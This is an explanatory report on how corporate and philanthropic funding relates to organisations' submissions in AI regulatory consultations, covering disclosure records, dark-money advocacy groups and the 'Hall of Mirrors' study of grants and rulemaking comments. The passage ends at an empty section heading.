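# How funding sources shape policy submissions in AI regulatory consultations

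## What is a regulatory consultation on AI, and who takes part?

In a regulatory consultation, a public body formally invites written views on a planned rule, law or strategy. Each written reply is called a submission, or a comment in the United States. In recent years governments in Europe, the Americas and Australia have consulted on artificial intelligence (AI), on subjects including safety rules and the use of copyright works in training. They have heard from AI companies, trade associations, universities, charities, think tanks and thousands of individuals. Many of the organisations depend on grants, fees or donations, and some of that money comes from companies that the planned rules would bind. This raises the question of whether an organisation's funding predicts or changes what it tells officials, and whether officials act on what they hear.

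Officials consult because outsiders know things they do not. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, gives the usual reasons in its recommendation *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018): agencies get fuller information, and their decisions gain legitimacy and public support. On AI, officials know much less than outside experts, who are seldom neutral. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) observe in *Lost in Translation*, a comparison of consultations in three countries, that officials rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, and that these experts often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate it. Officials who excluded everyone with a stake would lose much of the information the consultation is meant to collect.

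### What officials must do with the replies

Notice-and-comment rulemaking, the ordinary US procedure for making binding rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, imposes the heaviest duties on agencies. As the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes it, an agency first publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and names the legal authority behind it. The agency then takes comments, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through the website Regulations.gov. It must review the comments and may change the proposal. Finally, it publishes the rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and responses to the comments. The docket, a public file, holds the agency's documents and the comments.

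The Administrative Procedure Act requires US agencies to consider comments, but the duty to answer them comes largely from judges, as Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*. In 1977 a federal appeals court held that an agency could not leave vital questions from commenters completely unanswered, because a reasoned decision had to deal with them. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further and described answering "significant" comments as a procedural obligation under the Act itself. According to Levin, the requirement lets judges check that the agency considered the point, gives those who lose an explanation, and pushes officials to look at alternatives before they decide. A court can strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step, but an agency that answers a comment remains free to reject it.

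Much government policy falls outside this procedure. Agencies don't have to use it for guidance documents, general statements of policy, grants, contracts, or military and foreign affairs, and they can skip it where it would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. These exceptions matter a good deal for AI because so much federal activity on it has produced strategies, reports and guidance.

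An agency can issue a request for information (RFI) to gather views before it proposes a rule, or without proposing one. According to ACUS, agencies generally use RFIs while they are still deciding whether to act and what broad approach to take. The agency has no general legal duty to answer the replies, though ACUS recommends that an agency that later proposes a rule explain how the replies influenced it.

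The best-known US consultations on AI were of this kind. In February 2025 the White House science office asked for views on an AI Action Plan, a statement of policy priorities. The year before, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had asked about open model weights, the trained parameters of AI models that anyone can download. RFIs probably make up most federal consultations on AI, but the exact share is hard to give. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 AI dockets from 10 federal agencies but does not count RFIs separately from proposed rules.

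In the European Union the usual instrument is the call for evidence. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023) defines it as a document that describes a planned initiative, together with a public questionnaire for initiatives that need one. The questionnaire is the public consultation itself, and it must stay open for at least 12 weeks, according to a guide by EPHA (2025), a public health alliance. The Commission's guidelines also call for a factual summary within eight weeks of a public consultation, according to Euronews (2026). The EU treaty obliges the Commission to consult broadly, but the details come from standards the Commission first set for itself in 2002. Those standards have no real equivalent to the American duty to answer each significant comment or risk losing in court.

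These standards are in dispute. The EU Chemicals Platform's *Call for Evidence on the Communication on Better Regulation* (2026) records that in January 2026 the Commission asked for views on how to reconcile evidence-based policy with the need for urgent action. In its *Reply to the call for evidence on Better Regulation* (2026), the environmental law charity ClientEarth objected to the Commission's use of urgency exemptions and argued that open public consultation must remain the default.

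British ministers often have no statutory duty to consult, but if they choose to, the courts require them to do it fairly. The rules go back to a 1985 case about schools, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. Officials must consult while the proposal is still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and take the responses conscientiously into account when they decide. A claimant who shows that officials broke these rules can ask a judge to quash the decision. Courts enforce the British rules, as they do the American ones, but the British rules concern the fairness of the whole consultation more than the reply to any one submission.

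### How many reply

Six AI consultations give an idea of the scale. The Action Plan count comes from NITRD, the federal office for networking and computing research, which collected the responses. The European figure is for the 2020 White Paper on AI, which outlined the Commission's options before it proposed the AI Act, and comes from *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023). The British figure comes from the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

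| Consultation | Open | Submissions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, AI Action Plan | February–March 2025 | 10,068 published | NITRD |
| United States, NTIA on open model weights | February–March 2024 | 326 | Aaronson and Moreno |
| European Union, White Paper on AI | February–June 2020 | 1,216 | Tallberg and colleagues |
| Britain, copyright and AI | December 2024–February 2025 | 11,520 | UK government |
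| Australia, safe and responsible AI | June–August 2023 | 510, of which 447 published | Aaronson and Moreno |
| Colombia, AI roadmap | January–February 2024 | 73 | Aaronson and Moreno |

The totals are not strictly comparable. NITRD removed duplicates and off-topic replies before publishing. The British total includes many responses that repeated or built on template letters. For the White Paper, AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from an electronics industry association, gives a total of over 1,250. That total includes position papers submitted separately from the questionnaire, which probably explains the difference.

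Even the large numbers are modest by the standards of American rulemaking. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. About 25 million of them came from one 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, many through mass comment campaigns, in which a group hands out a template and thousands of people submit it with few or no changes. A raw count of comments can therefore mostly reflect how well a campaign was organised.

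The design of a consultation also affects who takes part. Colombia's science ministry gave people just over a week to comment and published its draft two days before the comment period began. NTIA asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Unlike a company with a policy department, a private person with an evening to spare usually cannot work through such a list.

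### Who replies

Researchers sort commenters by type. Individuals write on their own behalf, and companies write for their own business. Among companies, the frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the most direct interest in rules on AI. Trade associations represent the shared interests of the member companies that pay them, and trade unions do something similar for workers. Commenters also include academic institutions, such as universities, which do research and teaching, and public authorities, which are branches of the state such as city governments and other agencies.

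"Civil society organisation" is the loosest label, covering charities, consumer groups, campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that pursue a cause and do not distribute profits. A think tank publishes policy research and advice, funded by donors, companies, governments or an endowment. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify think tanks. Aaronson and Moreno group them with universities. Tran and colleagues use six types (individual, civil society, trade association or coalition, business, university, government), with no separate type for think tanks. Tallberg and colleagues combine companies and their trade associations in one business category, and put trade unions and public authorities under "other". Any comparison between studies has to allow for these differences.

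The share of responses from individuals varies widely between consultations. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments to NTIA, a third of them anonymously, and 161 of the 447 published submissions in Australia. In Colombia, only one of the 73 respondents fell into the "individual" category, and 42 came from academia. The mix looks steadier when individuals are left out. Companies and trade associations sent 39 of the 85 remaining comments to NTIA (46%) and 136 of the 286 remaining submissions in Australia (48%). In the European consultation, they sent 201 of the 505 submissions (40%) that Tallberg and colleagues analysed after excluding private citizens, bodies from outside the EU and 460 responses that did not identify the sender. Only 52 of those 201 business respondents worked in technology; the others included manufacturers, retailers and consultancies.

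Individuals appear to submit most of the comments in American AI consultations, but organisations submit a much larger share of the long, argued documents that an official might use. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments on federal AI dockets and set aside 10,452 that were shorter than two pages. Individuals had written about four fifths of those, and most of the rest were form letters. After further exclusions, 2,664 comments remained, and businesses were the largest group among them.

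In Britain, most consultation responses on copyright reflected the views of right holders and the creative industries, and a smaller number came from the technology sector. Both industries had money at stake but were on opposite sides, so there was no single industry position to fund.

None of these categories shows where an organisation gets its income. Tran and colleagues, for instance, assigned each organisation a code from the official US industry classification, which is based on main economic activity. A research institute funded by an endowment would get the same code as one funded by grants from a chip maker. Researchers therefore need other sources to identify funding ties, meaning any payment, membership fee, grant or gift in kind that links a commenting organisation to a party with a stake in the outcome.

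The written submissions also don't show everyone officials heard from. Alongside its written consultation, the Australian government held roundtables and an online town hall, with 549 attendances in all, but released no details of who attended. Some governments keep the written submissions private too. Aaronson and Moreno note that Canada does not publish them, for privacy reasons. A California working group received more than 60 submissions on its draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and summarised them without naming who had made which point. In such cases, outsiders can't match a position to a funder unless the organisation publishes its own submission.

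### Three claims about money

Suppose a chip maker funds a think tank, both then write to an agency to oppose a licensing rule, and the agency drops the rule. Concluding that the chip maker bought this result means making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

To test the claim that funded groups agree with their funders, a researcher needs to know who paid whom and what each side asked for. The researcher then has to compare how closely funded groups agree with their funders and how closely groups with no funding tie agree with each other. Two organisations can easily agree on a licensing rule by chance, or because nearly everyone opposes it.

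Saying that the funding caused the agreement is a stronger claim. The think tank may have opposed licensing for years, and the chip maker may have chosen to fund it for that reason, an explanation called selection. Under the rival explanation, persuasion, the think tank would have written something else, or nothing, without the money. Both explanations would produce the same two letters in the docket, so to tell them apart a researcher needs evidence of what the think tank said before it received the money, or of what similar groups said without it.

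The remaining claim is that the agreement changed policy. The measure here is responsiveness, or how far an agency's final text moves in the direction a comment asked for. Even a clear move does not prove influence, since the agency may have changed its mind for its own reasons. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for a related caution that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish regulatory capture. Capture means that an industry's influence leads regulation to serve the industry at the public's expense. Responsiveness is even harder to test for AI because requests for information are so common. Where an agency publishes no proposal beforehand, there is no first draft to compare with the final text, and many of the dockets that Tran and colleagues studied have not led to a regulation at all.

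## Who pays the organisations that make submissions, and how can this be traced?

Organisations that comment on AI rules receive money by several routes, only some of which leave a public record. A researcher can look for a payment in the recipient's records or the funder's. In the United States, the funder's records are often more useful because the law requires foundations to list their grants but keeps most nonprofits' donors out of public view.

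### How the money arrives

Funding is easy to trace when a company writes its own submission. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a study of corporate giving and federal rulemaking, notes that large corporations keep government relations specialists and lobbyists in Washington who watch the agencies daily. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, files a comment, it has paid for the comment and its name is on the document.

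Companies also pool this work through trade associations, which they fund with dues. The largest for data centres is the Data Center Coalition, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). Since 2024 the coalition has been setting up advocacy groups in eight states, with names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. An official who got a letter from Virginia Connects would need to know who set up the group to tell which industry was behind the letter. Trade associations commonly publish their members' names, but rarely what each member pays.

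Many companies also support think tanks as members or sponsors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists supporters who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year on its *Our Supporters* page. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, as well as an entry marked "Anonymous". The list doesn't give exact amounts, so a reader can't tell whether Amazon gave $11,000 or $1 million.

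The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, publishes its income by type of funder. CDT's *Financials* lists unaudited income of about $10.5 million for 2024, including $5.8 million from foundations and 24%, or roughly $2.5 million, from corporations. These figures show how much CDT depends on companies as a group, which readers can't tell from ITIF's list of names.

Some corporate money passes through a foundation, a separate nonprofit that the company sets up to make grants. Bertrand and colleagues started with 1,397 large American firms and found active foundations for 532 of them. Boeing, which is on ITIF's list of supporters, commented on more rules than any other firm they studied (1,174 between 2003 and 2016). The listing could mean the company or a foundation that bears its name. This matters for tracing the money because a foundation has to report its grants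 publicly but a company giving directly does not.

Direct corporate gifts therefore become public mainly when somebody chooses to announce them. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, an advocacy group that works on AI safeguards. It had given the group the same amount in February. Bertrand and colleagues excluded direct company gifts and executives' large personal gifts from their study because they could not trace them. They suspected that firms would use these channels for the influence they most wanted to hide.

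Private philanthropy is easier to trace. *Center for Democracy and Technology*, a page in the Packard Foundation's public list of grants, records a 36-month grant of $750,000 to CDT in 2023 and a 38-month grant of $1.2 million in 2025. Both were for general support, so CDT could spend the money on anything within its mission, including comments to agencies. The 2023 grant averages $250,000 a year, about 4% of what foundations gave CDT in 2024.

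Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, funds much of the work on AI safety. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It publishes a searchable database of grants with the recipient, amount and date, though not every grant is included. It usually takes a few minutes to check whether a think tank has received money from Coefficient Giving.

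Governments pay for some policy work too. In *Partners and Supporters*, the Data Foundation, a Washington group concerned with public data, lists federal agencies among its partners for specific projects. One is the White House science office, which ran the consultation on the AI Action Plan. A partnership need not involve money, so a researcher would have to check USAspending, the federal spending database, for a grant or contract.

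Gifts in kind are the hardest to trace. AI companies can give away computing time or prepaid credits for using their models. Anthropic, for example, has offered rare-disease researchers up to $50,000 each in Claude credits over six months. That programme is unrelated to policy, but similar credits given to a think tank could be worth as much as a cash grant and might never appear as a donation in the think tank's accounts.

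### Which records show which payments

| Record | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Form 990, the yearly return of most larger US nonprofits | Income, the size of large gifts, and grants the nonprofit itself made | Names of its donors |
| Form 990-PF, the return of private foundations | Grants made, and the foundation's own large donors | Gifts a company makes directly |
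| US lobbying reports | Client, payment, topic and body lobbied | Who funds the client |
| US election filings | Donors to super PACs | Donors behind a nonprofit that gives to a super PAC |
| EU Transparency Register | Companies' lobbying costs; budgets and largest donors of non-commercial groups | Smaller donors |
| Voluntary lists | Whatever the organisation chooses | Often the exact amounts |

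The American rules depend on which section of the tax code exempts an organisation. Section 501(c)(3) covers charities, including most think tanks and all private foundations. Section 501(c)(4) covers "social welfare" organisations, which have more freedom to lobby and campaign, and section 501(c)(6) covers trade associations. Section 527 covers political organisations, including super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates.

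Nonprofits list their larger contributors on Schedule B, an attachment to the return. The basic threshold for listing a donor is $5,000 in a year, according to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in its *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024). Many charities with broad public support can use a higher threshold, listing only donors who gave more than 2% of total contributions. In the IRS's example, a charity that raised $700,000 would not have to list someone who gave $11,000, because 2% of the total is $14,000. Under the same rule, the threshold for a think tank that raises $10 million would be $200,000.

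Outsiders usually cannot identify even the donors above the threshold. A charity gives the IRS their names, but the public copy of its return need show only the amounts. Trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups no longer give the IRS the names, as Inside Political Law (2020) reported when the Treasury finalised that change, but they must keep them on record in case the IRS asks. The IRS (2020) said at the time that the change would not affect transparency because the information open to the public stayed the same. This was true, since the public had never had a right to see those names on the annual return.

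Schedule B also leaves out some payments. It covers gifts of money or property but not fees for services, so a company that commissions a report from a think tank need not appear as a contributor. A nonprofit might also not list computing credits, because free use of a model looks more like a donated service than a gift of property.

Donors' tax returns fill part of the gap. A private foundation has to list its grants on Form 990-PF, and nonprofits that file the ordinary Form 990 list grants of more than $5,000 on Schedule I. Bertrand and colleagues built their study on such filings. Their data had no tax numbers for the recipients, so they had to match grants to nonprofits by name, city and state, which was laborious. This method can find a grant from a company's foundation to a think tank, but not a payment made directly by the company, because company tax returns are not public.

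This funding information arrives late. Under the rules in the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, a nonprofit that uses the calendar year must file by 15 May of the following year, but can get an automatic six-month extension. A grant made in January 2025 might therefore not appear in a return until November 2026, 22 months later. By then an agency will often have closed the consultation and acted on it. Multi-year grants add to the confusion, because a nonprofit may record all the money from a three-year grant as income in the year it was promised.

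Lobbying reports come out faster, every three months, but although they identify the organisation as the client, they generally don't show where its income came from. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists report their clients, their fees, the topic and the body they lobbied, such as the Senate or the Commerce Department. They don't have to report what they said. The Act also doesn't treat a written comment in a public proceeding as a lobbying contact, so an organisation can comment on AI rules without ever filing a lobbying report.

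The EU Transparency Register, which the European Parliament, Council and Commission run together, requires companies and trade associations to declare an estimate of what they spend each year on influencing EU policy. Groups that don't represent commercial interests must instead declare their total budget and main types of funding, and name any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget. An NGO with a budget of €2 million would therefore have to name only contributors who gave more than €200,000. Six companies could each give it €150,000, together supplying 45% of its budget, and it would not have to name any of them.

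No record covers every funding channel, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no tie exists. This biases studies of AI submissions, because open organisations, such as a think tank with a full donor list or a charity funded by large foundations, will seem to have more funding ties than organisations that disclose only what the law requires.

### Advocacy groups that need not name their donors

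The disclosure gap is widest for 501(c)(4) groups, several of which now work on AI in the United States. People often call them "dark money" groups, a term that the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses for groups that spend on elections without disclosing their sources. The center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, counts over $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That total can include only gifts that were disclosed or reported.

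Build American AI, Public First Action and Innovation Council Action take different sides on AI regulation, but all three are 501(c)(4) organisations and none has to name its donors. If any of them filed a comment on an AI docket, the agency normally could not tell from the comment who had paid for it.

Build American AI launched as an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at the time. By its own account, it had $50 million in the bank by the end of August 2026. Outsiders know something about where this money came from because super PACs such as Leading the Future have to name their donors. The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) from Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, shows that Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026. Four people gave $75 million of this.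 The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

Leading the Future's filing for 2025 also showed that the super PAC sent money to Build American AI, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. That part of Build American AI's income can therefore be traced, but election filings would not show any donors who gave to it directly.

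A name in an election filing can also mislead. Perplex AI Inc., one of Leading the Future's smaller donors, gave $100,000. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* identifies it as technically separate from Perplexity, an AI search company that cannot spend on elections itself because it is a government contractor.

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, so about $60 million had come from others. The group told Transformer that it does not comment on its donors.

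Transformer worked out a little more about the money by combining two public facts. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which had to report the transfers, and Anthropic had given its $20 million on condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, but the super PACs' filings listed only Public First Action as the source. The filings also listed six individuals who had given to the super PACs directly, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. His gift was personal and not the company's, but a researcher looking for funding ties would want to record it.

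Innovation Council Action launched in March 2026 and said it would spend $100 million. Its head, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, does not plan to name its contributors, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. The total is also uncertain. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that a 501(c)(4) need not disclose how much it has raised or spent until it files its annual return. Spending on federal election advertising and donations to a super PAC must be disclosed sooner, but Transformer could find no such records in June 2026.

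A company filing in Utah later named the group's three directors. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, reported that two of them were senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm of David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI. Craft replied that it was not a donor and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The filing lists who runs the group but not who funds it, so it cannot confirm whether Craft is a donor. In late October the group's director of government affairs registered as a lobbyist. Any later lobbying reports should show what the group lobbies on, but not who its donors are.

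Tracing the donors to a 501(c)(4) may lead only to other 501(c)(4)s, which do not have to name their own donors. Issue One, a group that works on money in politics, identified three previously unknown donors to Securing American Greatness, an earlier organisation that Budowich founded. The two largest, which gave $17 million and about $7.7 million, were 501(c)(4)s.

### Tracing one comment on the AI Action Plan

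The Digital First Project, a policy group that describes itself as a nonprofit, sent a comment to the White House consultation on the AI Action Plan in early 2025. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, later became executive director of Build American AI. To find out who paid for the comment, a reader would first search the tax returns of US nonprofits for the name on it.

Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that the Digital First Project has no legal existence of its own, so it has no tax return to trace. Leamer told Transformer that it was "a project within American Resolve", a 501(c)(4) set up in 2022. The trace depended on Leamer answering a journalist's question, and someone working only from the docket and the tax files might well have stopped there.

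American Resolve does file tax returns, and ProPublica, a news organisation, keeps copies in a free online database. In 2022 American Resolve received $505,000 in donations and spent $266,405. It paid $200,405 of that to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and spent nothing on payroll. In 2023 it had revenue of $547,000 and spent $399,473, including $344,038 paid to Targeted Victory. A vice president of Targeted Victory had founded American Resolve, and Leamer was also a vice president of the firm at the time.

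American Resolve's spending is quite well documented. Its return for 2022 lists a $20,000 grant to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group with Leamer on its board. But American Resolve took in over $1 million in two years, and its public returns do not name any donors.

The returns were also too old to cover the comment, which dates from 2025. When Transformer looked, the latest return was for 2024 and showed spending of $157,500, with no breakdown of where it went. If American Resolve keeps its accounts by the calendar year, its 2025 return was not due until May 2026, or November with the extension, months after the White House published the Action Plan in July 2025.

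The known records neither show that Meta funded the Digital First Project nor rule it out, so a careful study would enter the project's donors as unknown. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to run a national campaign against TikTok, and in early 2023 the Digital First Project ran advertisements against TikTok. This does not establish that Meta funded the project, because a payment to Targeted Victory is not a payment to American Resolve.

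The remaining option is to search the tax returns of foundations and other nonprofits for grants to American Resolve. This might identify a foundation or another advocacy group, but it would not reveal a company or wealthy individual who gave directly. Transformer asked Leamer for the donors to the Digital First Project, American Resolve and Build American AI. He did not provide them, and replied that Transformer's own funders included Open Philanthropy. Readers can check this because Transformer publishes a list of its donors.

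## Do corporate grants change what nonprofits tell regulators?

When a grant appears on a tax return, a researcher can compare what the recipient told regulators in years with and without the money. Bertrand and colleagues did this for comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 in *Hall of Mirrors*, the strongest study of the question. They found that after receiving a grant from a company's foundation, nonprofits comment more often on the same rules as the company, and their comments become slightly more similar to the company's. The agency's explanation of the final rule is also closer to the company's comment when a recent grantee has commented too. The evidence that grants affect how often nonprofits comment is much stronger than the evidence that grants affect what they write.

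### Linking grants to comments

The researchers collected the comments posted on Regulations.gov and used software to identify the 981,232 that came from organisations. They matched the organisations' names to companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500, and to nonprofits that had received a grant from any of those companies' foundations. This left 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had commented at least once.

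The companies made 16,008 comments and the nonprofits 52,488. The researchers counted everything an organisation sent about one rule in one year as a single comment, so that letter-writing campaigns would not dominate the data. The median company commented on five rules over the whole period and the median nonprofit on one.

Companies and the nonprofits they fund comment on the same rule fairly often. For about a tenth of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had funded in the same year or the year before also commented on the rule. On rules that the government classed as significant, often because they would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, agencies received three comments from nonprofits with a funding tie to a company that commented on the same rule for every five comments from companies.

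By a rough estimate, companies gave about $251 million a year to grantees that commented on the same rules as they did, compared with $538 million a year spent on lobbying the same agencies. Most of the giving probably had purposes other than political influence. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That study tested whether companies direct gifts to the districts of politicians who matter to them, which is a different kind of influence from comments on rules.

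### Grants and the decision to comment

A drug company's foundation is likely to fund health charities, and both the company and the charities are likely to comment on health rules. They would often do so without any grant. To deal with this, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time. For company *f*, nonprofit *g* and year *t*, their main equation is:

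CC(f,g,t) = β₀ + β₁ × D(f,g,t) + δ(f,g) + δ(t) + ε(f,g,t)

CC equals 1 if the company and the nonprofit commented on the same rule that year, and 0 otherwise. D equals 1 if the company's foundation gave the nonprofit a grant in that year or the year before. The firm-grantee fixed effect, δ(f,g), is a separate constant for each pair that controls for whatever stays the same about the pair throughout the period, such as a shared ideology or field of work. δ(t) controls for whatever affects all pairs in a given year, β₀ is a constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The main coefficient, β₁, measures how much more often a pair comments on the same rule with a recent grant than the same pair does without one.

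If a drug company and a patient group comment on the same rule every year, whether or not the group has a grant, they don't raise β₁, however close they are. A pair raises β₁ if the two comment on the same rule only after grants.

Most of the possible pairs have nothing to do with each other, so co-commenting occurs in only 0.175% of all combinations of company, nonprofit and year. The size of the grant effect depends heavily on what the comparison holds constant:

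| What the comparison allows for | Rise in co-commenting with a recent grant (percentage points) | Rise relative to the 0.175% average |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 1.167 | 667% |
| Year, plus how active each company and each nonprofit is | 0.727 | 415% |
| Year, plus everything constant about the pair | 0.133 | 76% |
| The pair, plus each company's and each nonprofit's activity in each year | 0.080 | 46% |

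The third row is the researchers' preferred estimate and the source of the often-quoted 76% increase. That is about 13 extra cases of co-commenting per 10,000 pair-years, added to a baseline of 17 or 18.

The drop from the first row to the third matters as much as the 76%. Almost nine tenths of the raw association disappears when each pair serves as its own comparison, because companies mostly fund nonprofits that are active on the same rules anyway. A researcher who only counted how often funders and grantees appear in the same AI docket would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the grants.

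The timing of grants supports the idea that they influence nonprofits' comments. In the 2018 working paper, Bertrand and colleagues separated grants by year. A grant in the year before was associated with a rise of 0.188 percentage points in the rate of co-comments, enough to more than double the average rate in that version of the data. Grants in the same year or the year after had no measurable association with co-comments. If companies and nonprofits were slowly drifting towards the same issues, some of the grants should have followed the co-comments. The lack of a link with later grants also counts against the idea that companies routinely reward nonprofits afterwards.

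The pattern was stronger on rules that attracted many comments from grantees and in industries where a few companies take most of the revenue. Both results make sense if companies use grants strategically, because influence is worth most on contested rules and a dominant company keeps more of the benefit.

### Does the wording change?

Commenting on the same rule is compatible with disagreeing about it, so the researchers also compared the texts. They used latent semantic analysis, an established method for judging whether documents deal with similar things. It starts by counting the words in each comment and ignoring their order. Words that appear in few comments get more weight than words that appear in nearly all of them. Each comment becomes a long list of numbers, called a vector, and the method compresses these lists so that words that tend to occur together count as related. The similarity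 of two comments *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

In an invented example with only two words, "cost" and "safety", and no weighting or compression, a company uses "cost" three times and "safety" once, which gives the vector (3, 1). A nonprofit's longer comment uses "cost" six times and "safety" twice, which gives (6, 2). The proportions are identical, so the similarity is 1. A nonprofit with the reverse emphasis, (1, 3), has a similarity to the company of (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 10, or 0.6.

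Again comparing each pair with itself, Bertrand and colleagues found that a recent grant was associated with a rise in similarity of 6.1% of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, this small shift would move a typical pair from the middle of the ranking to about the 52nd percentile. The estimate is also uncertain. Its standard error of 3.5% gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1% to 13%, so it is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

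Other versions of the analysis gave similar figures. When the researchers compared similar types of company and nonprofit commenting to the same agency, the rise was 3.2%, again significant only at the 10% level. Removing each organisation's habitual style, such as frequent technical jargon, raised the estimates slightly. A version without the pair constants gave a more precise estimate of 4.7%, but it could reflect lasting agreement between companies and the groups they choose to fund. All the estimates are positive, but it is still reasonable to doubt that grants change the wording at all.

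A similarity score also can't show whether the company or the nonprofit changed its position to match the other's. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes access to housing and credit for minorities. The next year both commented on a proposal to make lenders keep 5% of the risk on the mortgages they sold, and both wanted wider exemptions. The bank warned that some borrowers would get no loan, and the institute objected that a 20% down payment would keep families from buying homes.

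The researchers were careful not to allege deception. Responding to the case in Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, the institute's chief executive, Debra Gore-Mann, said that funding had never influenced its advocacy. She said the institute sees banks' comments that resemble its recommendations as evidence that its advocacy works. By her account, the bank had moved towards the nonprofit's position, but the score would be the same if the nonprofit had moved towards the bank's.

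Counting words can also miss disagreement, because "this rule will raise costs" and "this rule will not raise costs" use almost the same words. Bertrand and colleagues therefore checked whether grantees were using their donors' vocabulary to argue the opposite. They scored each comment's negativity by the weighted share of its words that appear on a list of negative terms built for financial texts, then measured the gap between the company's score and the nonprofit's. If grants tended to go to opponents who used similar language, the gap should have been wider after a grant. All six estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

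This makes it unlikely that the similarity comes from systematic opposition. But it also means the tone of the comments did not measurably converge after a grant. The score measures negativity, not policy position, so a company that finds a rule too strict and a charity that finds it too weak could look equally negative. Someone would have to read the comments to find out whether they asked for the same thing.

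### The agency's explanation of the final rule

To see whether companies gain from this, the researchers examined the discussion that an agency publishes with a final rule. They did not use the rule's legal text because it is too terse for the method and a single changed word can matter a great deal. They compared companies that had commented on the same rule, adjusting for how closely agencies usually echo each company.

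The agency's discussion was closer to a company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation, when at least one of the company's recent grantees had also commented. This would move a typical comment from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile. Agencies that regularly name commenters also mentioned the company's name 33% more often. Across all agencies the effect on mentions was much smaller, and in the working paper a company's chance of being named at all rose by only 1.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

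American agencies have to answer significant comments, and an agency that rejected a company's argument point by point would still repeat much of its vocabulary. Bertrand and colleagues therefore claim only that, "at a minimum", the company gets more of the regulator's attention. A plain-language summary of their study goes further than what they tested, describing the content of the regulations as closer to the company's comments.

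The Volcker Rule restricted banks' trading on their own account. Wells Fargo objected that the draft would require checks on every transaction, and the Black Economic Council, which the bank had recently funded, complained that the rule was too complex. The agencies noted that a number of commenters had raised Wells Fargo's concern, and reworded an exemption so that it applied to a trading desk's overall position. The bank got a change it wanted, but because several commenters had made the same point, nobody can tell whether the council's comment made any difference.

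A company that cares a great deal about a rule may write a better comment, lobby harder and mobilise its grantees all at once, which makes the grantees' effect hard to isolate. Controlling for the company's lobbying spending at the agency did not change the result, although lobbying reports measure that spending only roughly. In the working paper, Bertrand and colleagues also controlled for the length of the company's comment, which strongly predicted similarity. The estimate for grantees fell from about 17% to 12% of a standard deviation but remained significant. The researchers could not observe meetings and phone calls between the company and officials, so the association may still partly reflect other lobbying.

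### Selection or persuasion?

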